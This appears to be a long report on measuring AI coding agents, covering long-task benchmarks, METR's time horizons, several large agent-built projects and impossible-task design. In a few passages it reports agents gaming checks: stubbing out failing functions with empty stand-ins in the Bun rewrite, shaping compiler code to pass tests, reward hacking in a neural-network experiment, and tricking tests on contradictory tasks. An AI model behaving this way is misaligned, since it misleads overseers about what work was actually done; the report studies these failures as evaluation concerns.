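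Both approaches keep the tasks fixed but allow more freedom in the answers. But Senior SWE-Bench lacks one of the main advantages of a fixed test suite, because two agents no longer face exactly the same tests. If the testing agent writes a stricter test for one solution than for another, part of the difference in their scores will come from the testing agent.

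## Whether long tasks measure something that short ones do not

Even a suite with sound tests could miss abilities that only long tasks require. Agents fail more often as tasks get longer, but they would do so even if long tasks required no additional abilities. Suppose an agent must make four repairs, each with an independent 80% chance of success. Its chance of completing all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that a low success rate on long tasks is not, on its own, evidence of a weakness specific to them.

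Small error rates compound over a long task. An agent that succeeds at 90% of stages will complete a six-stage task 53% of the time and a seven-stage task 48% of the time. At 99% per stage, its chance of finishing stays above half for tasks of up to 68 stages. Two agents that succeed at 98% and 99% of short tasks get almost the same score on a test suite, but on a task made up of 69 such stages they would succeed 25% and 50% of the time. If compounding were the only difference between long and short tasks, long tasks would magnify differences between agents without measuring a new ability, and evaluators could calculate the results from short tasks.

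Long tasks can also be harder because their individual stages are more difficult, or because the agent's earlier work makes later stages harder, for example if the agent has left bugs in the code or lost track of the goal. Separate short tasks can include difficult stages, but they can't test how an agent copes with its own earlier work.

Whether a long task measures something that short ones do not depends more on how its stages are connected than on how many it has. Peng and colleagues contrast 100 independent renames with a change to a database's structure, which the storage code, the interface and the client program must each build on in turn. The renames involve more steps, but a mistake in one doesn't affect the next.

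### The horizon residual

Peng and colleagues propose comparing an agent's success on a whole task with the success that its performance on separate stages would predict. Evaluators first divide the task into stages, each with its own test of completion. They then start the agent at each stage from a checkpoint where the earlier stages are already complete, using the same model and scaffold throughout. If qᵢ is the agent's success rate at stage i, the predicted success rate for a task with n stages is:

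P_expected = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Peng and colleagues call this the product baseline. The evaluators then have the agent do the whole task without any resets, which gives its actual success rate, P_observed. The horizon residual is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two:

horizon residual = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

In the four-repair example, the expected rate is 41%. If the agent completes all four repairs only 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41 / 0.10), or about 1.41, meaning the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as expected from its results on single repairs.

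A positive residual means the agent does worse on the whole task than predicted from the separate stages. A value near zero means the prediction holds, as far as the data can show. A negative value means the agent does better than predicted, perhaps because it learns something useful at one stage or corrects an earlier mistake. If the expected rate is close to zero, the residual is unstable and a string of failures is weak evidence.

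The residual doesn't identify a cause. A value of 1.41 could mean that early edits had damaged the code, that a long record of commands had distracted the model, or that the agent had stopped checking its work. Evaluators can calculate a separate term for each stage, but a fault from the first repair may not cause a problem until the third. To test an explanation, they have to change one thing at a time, such as clearing the agent's history while keeping its code. Correlations alone can mislead. In SWE-Marathon, none of the 71 runs whose history was condensed partway through passed, compared with 8.9% of the others, but those runs may already have been failing.

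The evaluators' own choices can also produce a residual. An agent given a checkpoint labelled "update the interface" doesn't have to find out where to work, as it would in the full run. Evaluators may also give the separate stages more total time or money than the full run. Peng and colleagues therefore want evaluators to try several reasonable ways of dividing the task, and to draw a conclusion only if the residual has the same sign in all of them.

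An average success rate per repair can also give the wrong estimate for whole tasks. Suppose an agent always succeeds at the repairs in half of its four-repair tasks and makes each repair in the other half with 60% probability. Its average is 80% per repair, and applying that average to all four repairs gives a 41% success rate on whole tasks, but the expected rate is 56%. Evaluators have to multiply the rates within each task before averaging across tasks.

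The measure also needs a lot of data. With 100 runs of each repair and 100 of the full task, an approximate formula in the paper gives a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 2.0 around the value of 1.41. With 20 runs of each, the interval is from just above zero to 2.8. About 90% of the uncertainty comes from the full runs, which cost more than the repairs, so nobody is likely to calculate a precise residual for a project that costs $20,000 a run.

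### Comparing short and long work

Peng and colleagues argue for the method but report no results from it, and they found no earlier study that carried out the whole procedure. Three benchmarks do provide relevant comparisons. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) and *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the same tasks under two conditions, either starting each task from correct code or building on their own earlier work. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) compared scores on two different sets of tasks.

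| Benchmark | Score on separate tasks | Score on longer work | Same tasks in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChainSWE (average success per bug) | 58.9% | 36.5% | Yes |
| SWE-Milestone (score with partial credit) | Above 80% | 38.03% at best | Yes |
| SWE-EVO (GPT-5.2, tasks solved) | 72.80%, on SWE-bench Verified | 22.92% | No |

Of the three studies, only ChainSWE and SWE-Milestone separate the effect of continuous work from the difficulty of the tasks. All three used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so their scores are not a guide to what current agents can do.

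### Inheriting one's own mistakes

ChainSWE consists of 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects, arranged in 100 chains. Nearly all the chains have three bugs, and the fixes within a chain involve some of the same code. Jin and colleagues tested seven models, each with three ways of managing its history, and every combination did worse per bug when working on code that included its own earlier changes.

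When GPT-5.5 inherited its own code, its success rate fell from 62.5% on the first bug to 40.5% on the second and 28.2% on the third. The later bugs were not harder in themselves, since its success rate rose from 61.2% to 70.4% and then 75.9% when it started from correct code.

This decline came from the code left by the agents' earlier fixes, not from a growing record of old commands, since they began a new conversation for each bug. In a chain from MONAI, a medical imaging library, the human fix for one bug changed five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report. It later edited the right file correctly for another bug, but a test failed because of the missing changes. Among failures that Jin and colleagues could trace to a single shared file, omissions like this outnumbered unnecessary edits by about nine to one. Letting agents keep their earlier conversation raised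 the average success rate only from 36.5% to 36.9%.

The drop is much smaller for whole chains. Agents solved every bug in 20.0% of chains when each bug started from correct code, and in 17.0% when they continued from their own earlier changes. The horizon residual is therefore roughly ln(20.0 / 17.0), or 0.16.

The success rate on whole chains drops only slightly because an agent can complete a chain only if all its earlier fixes passed. Most of the drop in the success rate per bug must therefore come from chains in which the agent had already failed. The results for agents that periodically summarised their history fit this explanation. With inherited code, their success rate on the third bug fell from 68.4% to 20.6%, but their success rate on whole chains fell only from about 22% to 19%. This means that, with inherited code, they seldom solved the third bug unless they had also solved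 the first two.

ChainSWE is therefore good evidence that unrepaired failures harm later work, but much weaker evidence that agents get worse after a series of successes. Its scoring may also exaggerate the harm. The pass-to-pass tests for a later bug passed on code that already contained the earlier fixes. If the agent missed one of those fixes, some of these tests may fail even if it fixes the later bug, so one mistake can count as two or three failures.

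Jin and colleagues attribute 318 of 663 later failures to inherited code, because the same agent solved those bugs when it started from correct code. That count is probably too high. Agents' results vary from run to run, so a second attempt from the inherited code would also have solved some of those bugs.

Still, programming includes coping with one's own incomplete work, and suites that reset the code after each task don't measure that. Researchers can study it without a huge or open-ended project. ChainSWE reuses tasks from existing suites, keeps their automatic tests, and costs about $0.20 to $7 per chain, depending mostly on the model.

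### Larger pieces of work

SWE-Milestone uses larger tasks called milestones, each a group of related changes such as those needed for a new feature. Its 98 milestones come from seven projects in five programming languages and change 570 lines on average. When a milestone depends on earlier ones, the agent receives it only after submitting them. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% when it started each milestone from correct code and 21.1% when it worked continuously.

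These scores give partial credit, so the best continuous score of 38.03% does not mean that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 38% of the milestones. The highest rate of full completion was 13.37%, by Gemini 3 Pro. Deng and colleagues combine two quantities:

- Recall is the share of the required new tests that the agent makes pass.
- Precision is, roughly, the number of tests the agent fixes divided by the number it fixes or breaks.

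The score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it is low if either one is low. An average milestone has about 17 new tests and 6,218 existing tests that must continue to pass. Suppose an agent makes all 17 new tests pass but breaks 62 (1%) of the existing ones. Its recall is 100%, but its precision is 22.5% and its score is 37%. If the agent never repairs the fault, the same broken tests may also lower its score on later milestones. Some of the gap between 80% and 38% may therefore come from single mistakes that are counted several times.

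Recall rose at a fairly steady rate as the agents added working features, but precision soon stopped improving because broken tests accumulated. Deng and colleagues conclude that the agents could still write new code but struggled to keep the rest of the program working. The milestones that the agents fully completed were mostly early ones that depended on little previous work.

The overly strict tests that Ding found in SWE-Milestone affected both conditions, so they are unlikely to explain most of the gap. But the comparison doesn't give a horizon residual, because nobody has combined the separate scores into a prediction for a whole sequence of milestones.

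SWE-EVO's result is harder to interpret. Each of its 48 tasks gives the agent the release notes for the next version of a Python project and asks it to make all the changes they describe. The average human solution edits 611 lines in 21 files, compared with about 33 lines in SWE-bench. SWE-EVO also used different scaffolds from the one used for the Verified scores, and GPT-5.2 may have solved some Verified tasks from memory.

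Compounding could account for the entire drop. If a release contained four or five independent changes, each as hard for GPT-5.2 as a task in Verified, multiplying the success rates for each change would predict an overall rate of 20% to 28%. The actual rate was 22.92%, or 11 tasks out of 48. The changes may instead be harder or more closely connected, but we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right. SWE-EVO is still useful for deciding whether to give agents a whole release, because it shows that agents with high scores on Verified could rarely complete one.

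### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon doesn't describe how long an agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

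To estimate the horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and α and β are numbers that METR fits for each agent. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). For example, if t is in minutes, α is 6 and β is 1, the horizon is 64 minutes. The predicted success rate falls to 27% for a task twice that long.

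METR tries to use tasks that people couldn't easily divide among themselves. It would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. This excludes tasks that are long only because they combine unrelated short ones, but the time horizon still combines the effects of length and difficulty. Two tasks that each take a person two hours may differ greatly in their number of stages and their obstacles.

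In METR's tests of GPT-5, success depended heavily on the particular task, even among tasks of similar length. The model's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures came only from small random errors accumulating over time, it would have succeeded at each of these tasks about half the time, with only a 3% chance of getting the same result in all six runs of a given task.

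Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). They found that tasks became only slightly harder for AI as the time humans needed rose from two to 30 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Increasing a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

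### The latest horizon and its reliability

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that the best models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

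That is far beyond what METR could measure reliably in May, when it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves, and the best models were failing too few. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR, quoted in Understanding AI, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

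How METR analysed the data also mattered more as its tasks became too easy. In a March research note, METR (2026) explained that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Harder tasks should help METR find the point at which models start to fail. But timing people on tasks that take weeks is expensive, and a time horizon is only as accurate as the human times used to calculate it. Even in the earlier suite, 29% of those times were experts' estimates rather than measurements, and Cotra, who works at METR, says estimates were more common for the longest tasks.

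*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human times could matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals by about as much as individual testers differ from one another. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon, although ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR used stronger testers for harder tasks, which would bias the trend too.

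The new suite also includes tasks that depend more on judgement, and models did much worse on these. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff did not consider any of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent that can complete a week of well-specified programming may therefore fail at work that can't be checked automatically, even if that work takes a person much less time.

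## What large one-off projects showed, and how new they were

In the first half of 2026, agents wrote a C compiler and a web browser, rebuilt a popular web framework, and converted a program of more than half a million lines into another programming language. Supporters of open-ended testing often cite these projects, which were far longer than any task in SWE-bench. But the models had almost certainly trained on the code of similar programs, so how much the projects show about agents' ability depends partly on how new the work was.

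### New to whom?

A task can be new in one respect and old in another:

- It is new to the world if nobody has solved it or a close equivalent.
- It is new to the model if neither the task nor a close equivalent was in the training data.
- It is new to the person writing the test if that person knows of no earlier version.

To judge whether a model remembered an answer, evaluators need to know whether the task was new to that model. A company's private billing system is new to a model that has never seen the code, although the company's programmers solved the problem years ago. A test writer may invent a puzzle without knowing that a student posted the same one on GitHub in 2015. Even a task that seems new to the world may be familiar to a model, because developers can train on exercises they never publish. Outsiders can rarely check this, since most companies keep their training data secret.

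Novelty is also a matter of degree, because people can disagree about what counts as a close equivalent. The C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote was new code, but programmers have been writing C compilers for half a century.

Similarly, a program can be new in its text, its design or its methods. A line-by-line translation from C to Rust has new text but keeps the old program's design. A program with an original design may still use only textbook methods.

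François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that skill at a task is weak evidence of general ability, because developers who know the task in advance can give a system almost any level of skill through built-in knowledge or enough practice. A chess program can beat every human player and still be unable to learn draughts. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows. He wanted the test tasks to be new to both the system and its developers, who could otherwise prepare it for them.

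By this standard, a C compiler is weak evidence of general ability if the model has trained on other C compilers, though it is still good evidence that the model can write one. Most paid programming is fairly familiar to models too, so a company choosing an agent may not care much about novelty. Novelty matters far more for predicting whether agents will solve problems that nobody has solved.

### A C compiler for $20,000

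A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. Carlini describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one in Rust. The goal was to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Each agent worked in a loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended. To claim a task, an agent wrote a small file to a shared folder, which stopped the others from taking the same task. The agents had no leader and no internet access. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000.

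Carlini specified a few points of the design but spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Work on the kernel was harder to divide, because every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

To get around this, he used GCC, the standard compiler, as a reference. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the selected files. If it failed, the script recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow down the cause. The agents could then fix different bugs in different files at the same time.

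The finished compiler passed 99% of GCC's "torture tests", programs designed to expose compiler faults. It compiled a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, as well as the database PostgreSQL and the game Doom. But even with all its optimisations turned off, GCC produced faster code. The new compiler also relied on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own output for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32.

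Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that already worked. Kapoor and colleagues put the size limit at around 100,000 lines of code. That limit applied to one model in one setup, not to agents in general, since the browser and language conversion projects both produced far more code.

### What outsiders found in the compiler

Within hours of the release, a user reported that the "hello world" program in the compiler's instructions did not compile on a new installation of Fedora or Ubuntu. *CCC vs GCC* (2026) traces the fault to the compiler looking in the wrong folders for two standard files. The complaint spread widely because it made the whole project look like a failure. The fault reveals little about how well the compiler handles C, but it shows that a compiler can pass 99% of tests and still have a problem that many users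 will meet as soon as they try it.

*CCC vs GCC* also reports an independent trial in which the compiler processed all 2,844 of the kernel's C files without an error, but linking them into a single program failed with about 40,000 errors. Carlini had built a working kernel, so the difference may be due to the kernel's settings or the version of the compiler.

The same trial used the compiler to build SQLite, a small database. The resulting build returned correct results for every query but took two hours and six minutes to finish a set of operations that took 10.3 seconds when SQLite was built using GCC with optimisation turned off. That is 737 times as long, though one query accounted for about 98% of the time. The other operations took roughly 10 to 15 times as long as with GCC.

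*CCC vs GCC* attributes the slowdown to poor use of registers, the processor's fastest storage, which made each step about four times slower, and to larger code, which made the program another two to three times slower. Together these would make the program up to 12 times slower, however many steps it ran, so they can't explain why the one query was 158,000 times slower. The compiled database was probably doing far more work than it should have, which suggests a compiler error that checking only the answers would miss.

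In Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), a compiler specialist tested the compiler on examples of rarely used features from a book on the C standard. It handled many of them, including complex numbers and awkward rules about where names apply. But it also accepted programs that a C compiler must reject, such as ones that declare the same variable twice in one place. The specialist suggests this is because models train mostly on code that compiles. Tests made up only of valid programs would not reveal the problem.

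### How original the compiler was

Shape of Code reports that a search for some of the compiler's comments found no matches elsewhere. Lattner (2026), who created the compiler framework LLVM, concluded in *The Claude C Compiler* that Claude had in effect translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust. He recognised LLVM's concepts and the names of some of its instructions. Both findings can be true, because a search for matching text won't detect a translation.

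Lattner wrote, "I see nothing novel in this implementation." In his view, the agents had written new code using a familiar design and methods. He compared the result to the early work of a strong undergraduate team, but still considered it a milestone because the agents had kept a large system coherent.

### One project for successive models

Carlini gave every model in the Claude 4 series the same project, writing a compiler. He wanted to find out what models can barely do, so that people can prepare for what later models will do reliably. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first to write one that passed large test suites, but it still failed on every large real program, and Opus 4.6 was the first to write one that could compile such programs.

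Used this way, the project is a fixed test with one task. It shows progress more concretely than a rise of a few points on a benchmark, because each model's compiler could do something the previous one could not. But Carlini does not say whether the earlier models also worked in teams of 16, so the scaffold may account for part of the improvement.

### Cursor's browser

In January, Cursor had hundreds of agents build a web browser, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents worked for close to a week and wrote over a million lines. Goldman (2026) reports in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build* that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, posted that the browser "kind of works", and that the post drew more than six million views.

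Much of what Lin learned was about coordination. In an earlier arrangement, all the agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file. Twenty agents worked at the pace of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for one another. They also avoided difficult tasks. Lin had more success after assigning separate roles: planners created tasks, workers completed them, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue.

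The cost is unclear. Lin refers to trillions of tokens, while Kapoor and colleagues estimate about three billion, costing $10,000 to $50,000.

The evidence of success was also thin. Lin told Willison in an interview that he chose a browser because it was ambitious and well specified, and because people could see how well it worked. But his announcement gave no test results. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) criticized the announcement for not identifying a working version or explaining how to build one. Lin soon released a newer version that fixed the build problems. Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) describes a mostly correct Google home page with badly styled buttons and a huge stray plus sign. Lin told Willison that the team had never meant the browser for real use.

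Truell had said that the part of the browser that displays pages was written "from-scratch" and included its own system for running JavaScript. nindalf, a commenter on Hacker News, found that the project used existing libraries to read web pages and style sheets and to run JavaScript. Two came from Servo, another browser engine. According to *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, the agents had chosen nearly all the libraries themselves, including one that arranges the elements on a page, which Lin hadn't intended. Reading a page is only part of displaying it, so nindalf went too far in dismissing the browser as Servo with extra steps. But the project is poor evidence that agents can write the parts they imported.

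The size of the program is not good evidence either. A developer known as embedding-shapes used a single agent to build another browser in three days. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that this browser had 20,000 lines of Rust and could display web pages without outside Rust libraries, though it left images and text to the operating system. The two browsers may not have had the same features, but a basic browser clearly did not need a million lines.

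### Rebuilding Next.js in a week

Next.js is a popular framework for building websites, but companies other than its maker have found it hard to host, partly because it uses its own build tools. In February, Steve Faulkner, an engineering manager at Cloudflare, used Claude to write vinext, a replacement built on Vite, a more widely used tool. Faulkner reports in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* that the work took less than a week and cost about $1,100. Cloudflare had tried to build a replacement once before, as had other companies.

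Faulkner spent a couple of hours planning the design with Claude, then assigned it one small task at a time. He accepted the code if the tests passed; otherwise, Claude received the error messages and tried again. He regularly had to redirect Claude, and he decided the design and priorities himself. The result is therefore better evidence of what an engineer can do with an agent than of what an agent can do alone.

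Faulkner reports that vinext covered 94% of the features Next.js offers to programmers. Vinext had over 2,000 tests, some copied from Next.js. At launch it couldn't generate fixed pages in advance, and Faulkner warned that it had not yet handled much real traffic. Kapoor and colleagues note that other developers later found security limitations.

In Faulkner's headline result, vinext built a sample site 4.4 times as fast as Next.js. With the previous version of Vite, vinext was only 1.6 times as fast, so much of the gain came from the newer Vite, which the agent didn't write.

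Faulkner says the project suited AI because Next.js has extensive documentation that models have trained on, its tests gave the agent an exact target, and Vite already handled much of the hard work. He thinks it would have gone much worse if any one of these had been missing. The project's least familiar feature may be one that checks which pages people visit and prepares only those in advance. Faulkner doesn't say whether Claude or Cloudflare's staff came up with the idea.

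### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. It consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory largely by hand, and memory mistakes caused many of Bun's crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes converting it to Rust, which prevents many such mistakes automatically. Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

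The conversion took 11 days in May, with up to 64 agents working at once. Bun put the cost at about $165,000 and estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. For each piece of code, one agent wrote the Rust version and at least two others looked for faults in it, without seeing the first agent's reasoning. Sumner watched the process and changed the instructions when it went wrong. When he asked the agents to make all the code compile, some replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins.

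Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so they worked equally well on the Zig and Rust versions. They make over a million checks on each of three operating systems. Sumner merged the new code only after every test passed, and says he didn't skip or delete any.

The conversion still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Many came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an important operation was inside a line that Rust leaves out of finished programs, so the feature worked in the developers' test version but failed in the version for users. In another, an agent left a temporary value in the code, which reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit.

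Of the four projects, Bun's rewrite from Zig to Rust has the best evidence of practical success. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, and Bun reports that hardly anyone noticed the change. The planned first Rust release also fixes 128 bugs present in the last Zig release. But the rewrite was the least novel of the four tasks, since the agents had the complete original program and tried to reproduce its structure.

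### How much of the scoring fixed tests did

| Project | What the agents could build on | How people judged success | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Knowledge of existing compilers; GCC as a reference | Compiler test suites, and whether real programs compiled and ran | The code, but apparently not the design or methods |
| Browser | Published web standards and existing libraries | Mostly by looking at the pages it displayed | The large-scale coordination of agents |
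| Next.js | Documentation, existing tests and Vite | Tests and the share of features covered | A version that runs on Vite, and the use of traffic data |
| Bun | The complete program in Zig | The existing test suite, then use by real customers | A version in Rust |

All four projects recreated a well-documented kind of software, and much of the scoring in three of them relied on fixed tests or a reference program. The exception was the browser, whose success was also the hardest to establish. This weakens the claim that large projects are an alternative to automatic tests, since the most convincing projects needed a great many such tests.

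However, unlike in SWE-bench, the agents could use the tests throughout the work, so the tests guided the agents as well as scoring them. Lattner saw signs that the agents had designed parts of the compiler to pass the tests instead of solving the general problem. A 99% score on tests that agents have worked towards for two weeks is weaker evidence of coding ability than the same score on hidden tests.

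Fixed tests established that the programs mostly worked, but people found many of the most informative faults by using the software in ways the tests didn't cover. These faults include the "hello world" error, the invalid programs that the compiler accepted and the 19 faults in Bun. Outsiders could look for faults only because the companies had released the code. This access matters because all four original accounts came from people whose companies sell the model, the coding tool or the hosting service involved.

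Agents did worse on a less familiar project described by Kapoor and colleagues. Researchers asked Claude Code and Codex to train a neural network to act as a general-purpose computer. Both agents resorted to reward hacking when they worked alone. With human guidance, Claude Code succeeded, and its network could carry out multi-step calculations absent from its training data. One experiment can't show that novelty caused the failures, because the task may have been harder in other ways too.

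### Ways to check for novelty

The simplest check of novelty is whether a task is newer than the model's training data, as in SWE-bench-Live. All four projects pass because these particular programs didn't exist when the models were trained, though the training data already included a great deal about C, web pages and Next.js.

Unpublished questions, such as research problems with unreleased results, give more protection. But their writers can't be sure the questions are new, because someone may have published an equivalent under another name.

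Changing the programming language, as MirrorCode does, doesn't make a task entirely new. The agents that wrote the compiler in Rust couldn't copy code from LLVM and GCC, which are mostly in C++ and C, but they could reuse the design. A poor result in a rare language is also ambiguous, since the agent may understand the problem but not know the language well.

Checks for memorised code, like Epoch AI's for MirrorCode, can also miss a borrowed design. Evaluators can instead compare the finished program with known solutions, using text searches to find direct copying and experts to recognise borrowed designs. But experts can't easily tell copying from ordinary learning, and Lattner points out that he learned from GCC when he built his own C compiler. Shared mistakes or arbitrary details would be stronger evidence of copying, because programmers working independently would be unlikely to produce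 the same ones.

A more direct check would be to change the task so that a remembered answer is wrong. For example, evaluators could invent a version of C in which array indexes start at one and division always rounds up. They could modify an existing compiler to produce the correct results and give agents equally clear instructions for both languages. If an agent's compiler passed 99% of the tests for ordinary C and 60% for the altered version, much of its success probably depended on familiarity with C. None of the four projects included a comparison like this.

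### How a project loses its novelty

Anthropic published the compiler's code, design notes and full history, so later models can train on them, as well as on public discussion of its faults and other people's improvements. *lccc*, a modified version of the compiler, improves its use of registers, one of the original's main weaknesses. On four of *lccc*'s six published speed tests, the programs it compiles take 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as GCC's optimised ones. By learning from this code, a future model could write a compiler that produces much faster programs than Opus 4.6's does, without being any better at designing compilers.

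Carlini's comparison of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 doesn't have this problem, because both models came before the release. The same comparison with a model trained after February 2026 would be much harder to interpret, even if the agent had no internet access. The second browser appeared within weeks of Cursor's, too soon for a model to have trained on Cursor's code. An agent with internet access could still have read that code.

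Evaluators could estimate how much exposure to the published code helps by letting an older model consult it. If the older model then did nearly as well as a newer one, exposure could explain most of the newer model's advantage. Evaluators could also keep a second project of similar difficulty secret for later comparisons, though the match in difficulty would be hard to confirm.

Keeping the code secret would preserve a project's novelty for longer, but outsiders could not check the results. Publishing logs, as Kapoor and colleagues advise, creates the same conflict, because later models can learn from the logs how an agent solved each problem. But a public project, like a saturated benchmark, can still help measure how cheaply and reliably agents work.

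## What tasks that look impossible can measure

Carlini kept giving Claude models the same compiler project to find out what they could barely do. Some researchers go further and set tasks that no agent has completed, or that no agent could complete honestly. Success on such a task can be very informative, but failure is hard to interpret without knowing why the task looked impossible.

### Three reasons a task can look impossible

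A task may look impossible because nobody has done it, like proving an open mathematical conjecture, and it may or may not be possible. Other tasks are possible, but not with the time, money or information the agent has. For example, a programmer who could rebuild a database in a year can't do it in an afternoon. A task's requirements may also contradict each other, so that it has no honest solution.

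| Why the task looks impossible | Example | What a pass suggests | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has solved it | An unproved conjecture | A new ability, if the check is sound | Very little |
| The agent has too little time, money or information | Copying a command that the documentation doesn't mention | Unusual efficiency, a lucky guess or outside help | Perhaps only that the limits were too tight |
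| The requirements contradict each other | A function must recognise primes, but a test says 7 isn't prime | The agent broke its instructions | The agent was honest, or tried to cheat and failed |

People often can't tell in advance which reason applies. The engineers who repaired SWE-bench Pro found tasks that looked too hard for every agent until they added a missing rule to the instructions.

Agents can also fail because their developer has restricted them. In independent tests, Claude Fable 5 refused some prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows that this happened on 100% of ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs. Those runs don't show how well Fable 5 itself can rebuild a program.

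### How much one success or failure reveals

Suppose an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong agent has a 30% chance of completing a very hard project on each run, and a weak one has a 0.1% chance. If the agent succeeds on its first run, the probability that it is strong is:

0.5 × 0.30 / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.001) = 99.7%

If it fails, the probability is:

0.5 × 0.70 / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.999) = 41%

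A success is strong evidence that an agent is strong, because a strong agent is 300 times as likely to succeed as a weak one. Even strong agents fail 70% of the time, so it takes 16 failures in a row to show that an agent is weak as convincingly as one success shows that it is strong.

This imbalance depends on the task being hard. If strong agents completed a task 99.9% of the time and weak ones 70% of the time, a single failure would be more informative than a single success.

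The calculation also assumes that every success is genuine. Suppose the agent finds a published solution or tricks the tests in 10% of the runs that would otherwise fail. A strong agent will then appear to succeed 37% of the time and a weak one about 10%, so one success raises the probability that the agent is strong only to 79%. The table also includes the case of a project so hard that strong agents complete it only 1% of the time.

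| Strong agent's success rate | Chance it is strong after one failure | After one success, if all successes are genuine | After one success, with 10% false successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 99.7% | 79% |
| 1% | 49.8% | 91% | 52% |

When a task looks impossible, false successes make a pass almost useless as evidence, so the task needs a much stricter check than an ordinary one.

The false-success rate can be much higher than 10%. In Cursor's test, access to published fixes cut Opus 4.8's failures on SWE-bench Pro by about half. If restricting that access had no other effect, about half of the runs that would have failed without it succeeded with it. At that rate, one success in the 30% example would raise the probability that the agent is strong to only 56%.

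Failures are also weaker evidence of an agent's ability if the task may be broken. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that no program could pass the tests. After 16 failures in a row, the agent would still have a 17% chance of being strong, compared with 0.3% if the task were known to be possible.

### Why every model scored zero on ProgramBench

In May 2026, Meta released *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether nine models could rebuild 200 programs, from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. The setup resembled MirrorCode's, except that agents couldn't see any of the tests and could use any programming language. They had up to six hours and 1,000 steps.

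Another agent with full access to the original code wrote most of the tests. It measured which lines its tests had reached and kept adding tests for the rest. The researchers then discarded any test that the original program did not pass reliably, and any that a dummy program could pass. The median task has 770 tests, and an agent must pass all of them to solve it.

None of the nine models solved any of the tasks. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks.

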